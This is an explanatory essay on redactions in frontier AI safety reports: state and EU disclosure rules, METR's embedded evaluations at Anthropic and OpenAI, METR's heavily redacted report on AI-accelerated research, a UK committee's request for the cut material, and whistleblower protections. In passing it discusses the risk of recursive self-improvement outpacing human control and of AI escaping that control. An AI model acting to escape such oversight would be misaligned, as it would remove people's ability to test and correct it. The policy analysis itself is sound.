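The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law. The two laws' grounds for redaction are therefore probably much the same. The final Act requires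 no outside audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. Latham & Watkins add that neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must post it online, with any redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public or national security. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the company sends the state the redacted report too. Officials therefore start with no more information than the public about what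 was removed.

### Fuller reports for European regulators

The EU's code of practice gives a regulator much more information and the public somewhat less. Signatories must give the EU AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and they may redact either document only if a national security law requires them to. That exception could matter if the US government classified its assessment of an American model, because the company could not then share the assessment with the AI Office.

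Signatories publish summaries for the public only so far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards, and the code does not require them to explain each omission. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only information they strictly need. A journalist could ask for a model report under the EU's law on access to documents, but that law protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

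| Rules | Grounds for cutting the public version | Who outside the company sees the full version |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Nobody automatically |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audit reports) | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | The auditor |
| EU code of practice | Commercial sensitivity, effectiveness of safeguards | The AI Office |

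### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies have also begun to give outside evaluators access to information withheld from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from the nonprofit METR would get access similar to that of employees. The company explained that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools.

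Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR has secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic made any redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

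OpenAI announced its own terms in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. A delay can do as much harm as a redaction, because a report published after a model's launch cannot influence the decision to launch it.

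Evaluators also have to prevent leaks of what they learn. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support this, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared. METR disclosed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that its reviewers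 had read five passages missing from the public version, so at least one outside group knew what had been cut.

In several earlier reports, METR could tell readers that the redactions mattered little. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of it had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

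### A report with most of its evidence missing

METR could not offer that reassurance in its November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The ability to speed up AI research is dangerous because a model that improves its successors could make AI advance faster than people can test or control it.

Readers do get the conclusions. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A year's progress at the earlier rate would then take about six months, or between four and nine months across the range. METR also thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

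The report also describes what METR saw. A passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data on each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. METR reported finding no such bottlenecks, which is perhaps its most alarming conclusion, but a reader who expects a chip shortage to slow research cannot see how METR dealt with that possibility.

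A notice at the top of the report gives Anthropic's reason for the redactions, and a table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The report is about as candid as a redacted report can be, but readers still cannot test its conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate.

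Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had described this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. Anthropic has compared METR's team to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners can check the books against well-known accounting rules. Until AI evaluators have such rules, their readers need to see more of the evidence than a bank's customers do.

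### Safety or commercial advantage?

Anthropic described its cuts to the METR report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason fits both a commercial motive and a safety motive. A rival that learned a better way to train models might take Anthropic's customers and might also speed up a race that Anthropic's chief executive has publicly asked companies to slow. Readers cannot tell which concern mattered more, and people inside the company might find it hard to separate them.

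A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. On 4 December Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the redacted information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called it "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. White did not suggest that the information would help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer, so the only safety argument for withholding it is that releasing it could speed up the race between developers.

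The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that commercial secrets might need to stay unpublished but argued that the company could still show them to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report too, by subpoena if necessary.

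Byrne's request is a useful test of a company's motives. If the company's concern is that rivals will read the material, it should be much more willing to give a confidential copy to legislators, who do not build AI models, than to publish it. But a refusal would not prove that the company cares only about money, because a parliamentary committee may be worse than METR at protecting technical secrets.

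A company's reason for withholding information is sometimes clear. If it withholds an unpatched software flaw, it is plainly protecting users, and it can promise to publish the details after the repair. Withholding its computing costs mostly protects its business. The two motives are harder to separate for training methods and measurements of research speed, which are what METR most needed to judge how close Anthropic was to its own threshold.

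A small omission from the public version of Anthropic's August risk report hid the company's doubt about whether it had already crossed one of its thresholds. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which the threshold applies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was a defensible best guess, but disclosing the doubt would have taught a rival very little about how to train a model. METR's review made the doubt public in November.

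An evaluator who has read the redacted passages could label each redaction as protecting security, public safety or trade secrets. These labels would help readers a great deal while revealing little. California already requires something close to this, but only in documents that companies publish to comply with SB 53, which do not include an evaluator's independent report. A company could still choose the most flattering label when several fit, so the evaluator would need the right to publish its disagreement.

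### Whistleblowers and secret information

An employee who thinks a redaction hides something dangerous may be the only person both able and willing to point it out. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or company policies to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also accept anonymous internal reports and send the person who made one monthly updates. In a retaliation case, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway.

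SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who came across the same document would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees, so SB 53 probably does not protect them. It also does not protect someone who takes a company secret to a journalist or to METR. New York's final Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState, but Illinois extended its existing whistleblower law to AI safety reports, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

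Trade secret law is less of an obstacle to reporting than employees may fear. A 2016 US law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. In the EU, the 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it leaves national rules on classified information in place.

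A state law cannot authorise anyone to give classified test results to a state attorney general who lacks clearance. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a testing agreement might override both the law's duty to publish and its protection for employees. Someone with a clearance can challenge the classification under Executive Order 13526, which forbids retaliation for doing so, or take a concern to an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can receive classified information. American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence for giving classified information to the press.

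Federal employees who disclose information with a lesser marking may still have whistleblower protection, as the Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money, soon after warning them of a possible hijacking plot. He told a reporter, and the agency dropped the plan. It later fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information", an unclassified marking that is now a category of CUI. The government argued that its regulations prohibited the disclosure. The Court ruled for MacLean because federal employees lose whistleblower protection only when a statute forbids a disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs.

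Under the ruling, if the president created a CUI category for dangerous AI capabilities by policy alone, a government tester who told a reporter about a grave danger that officials were ignoring might still have legal protection. The tester would have none if officials had marked the finding Secret.
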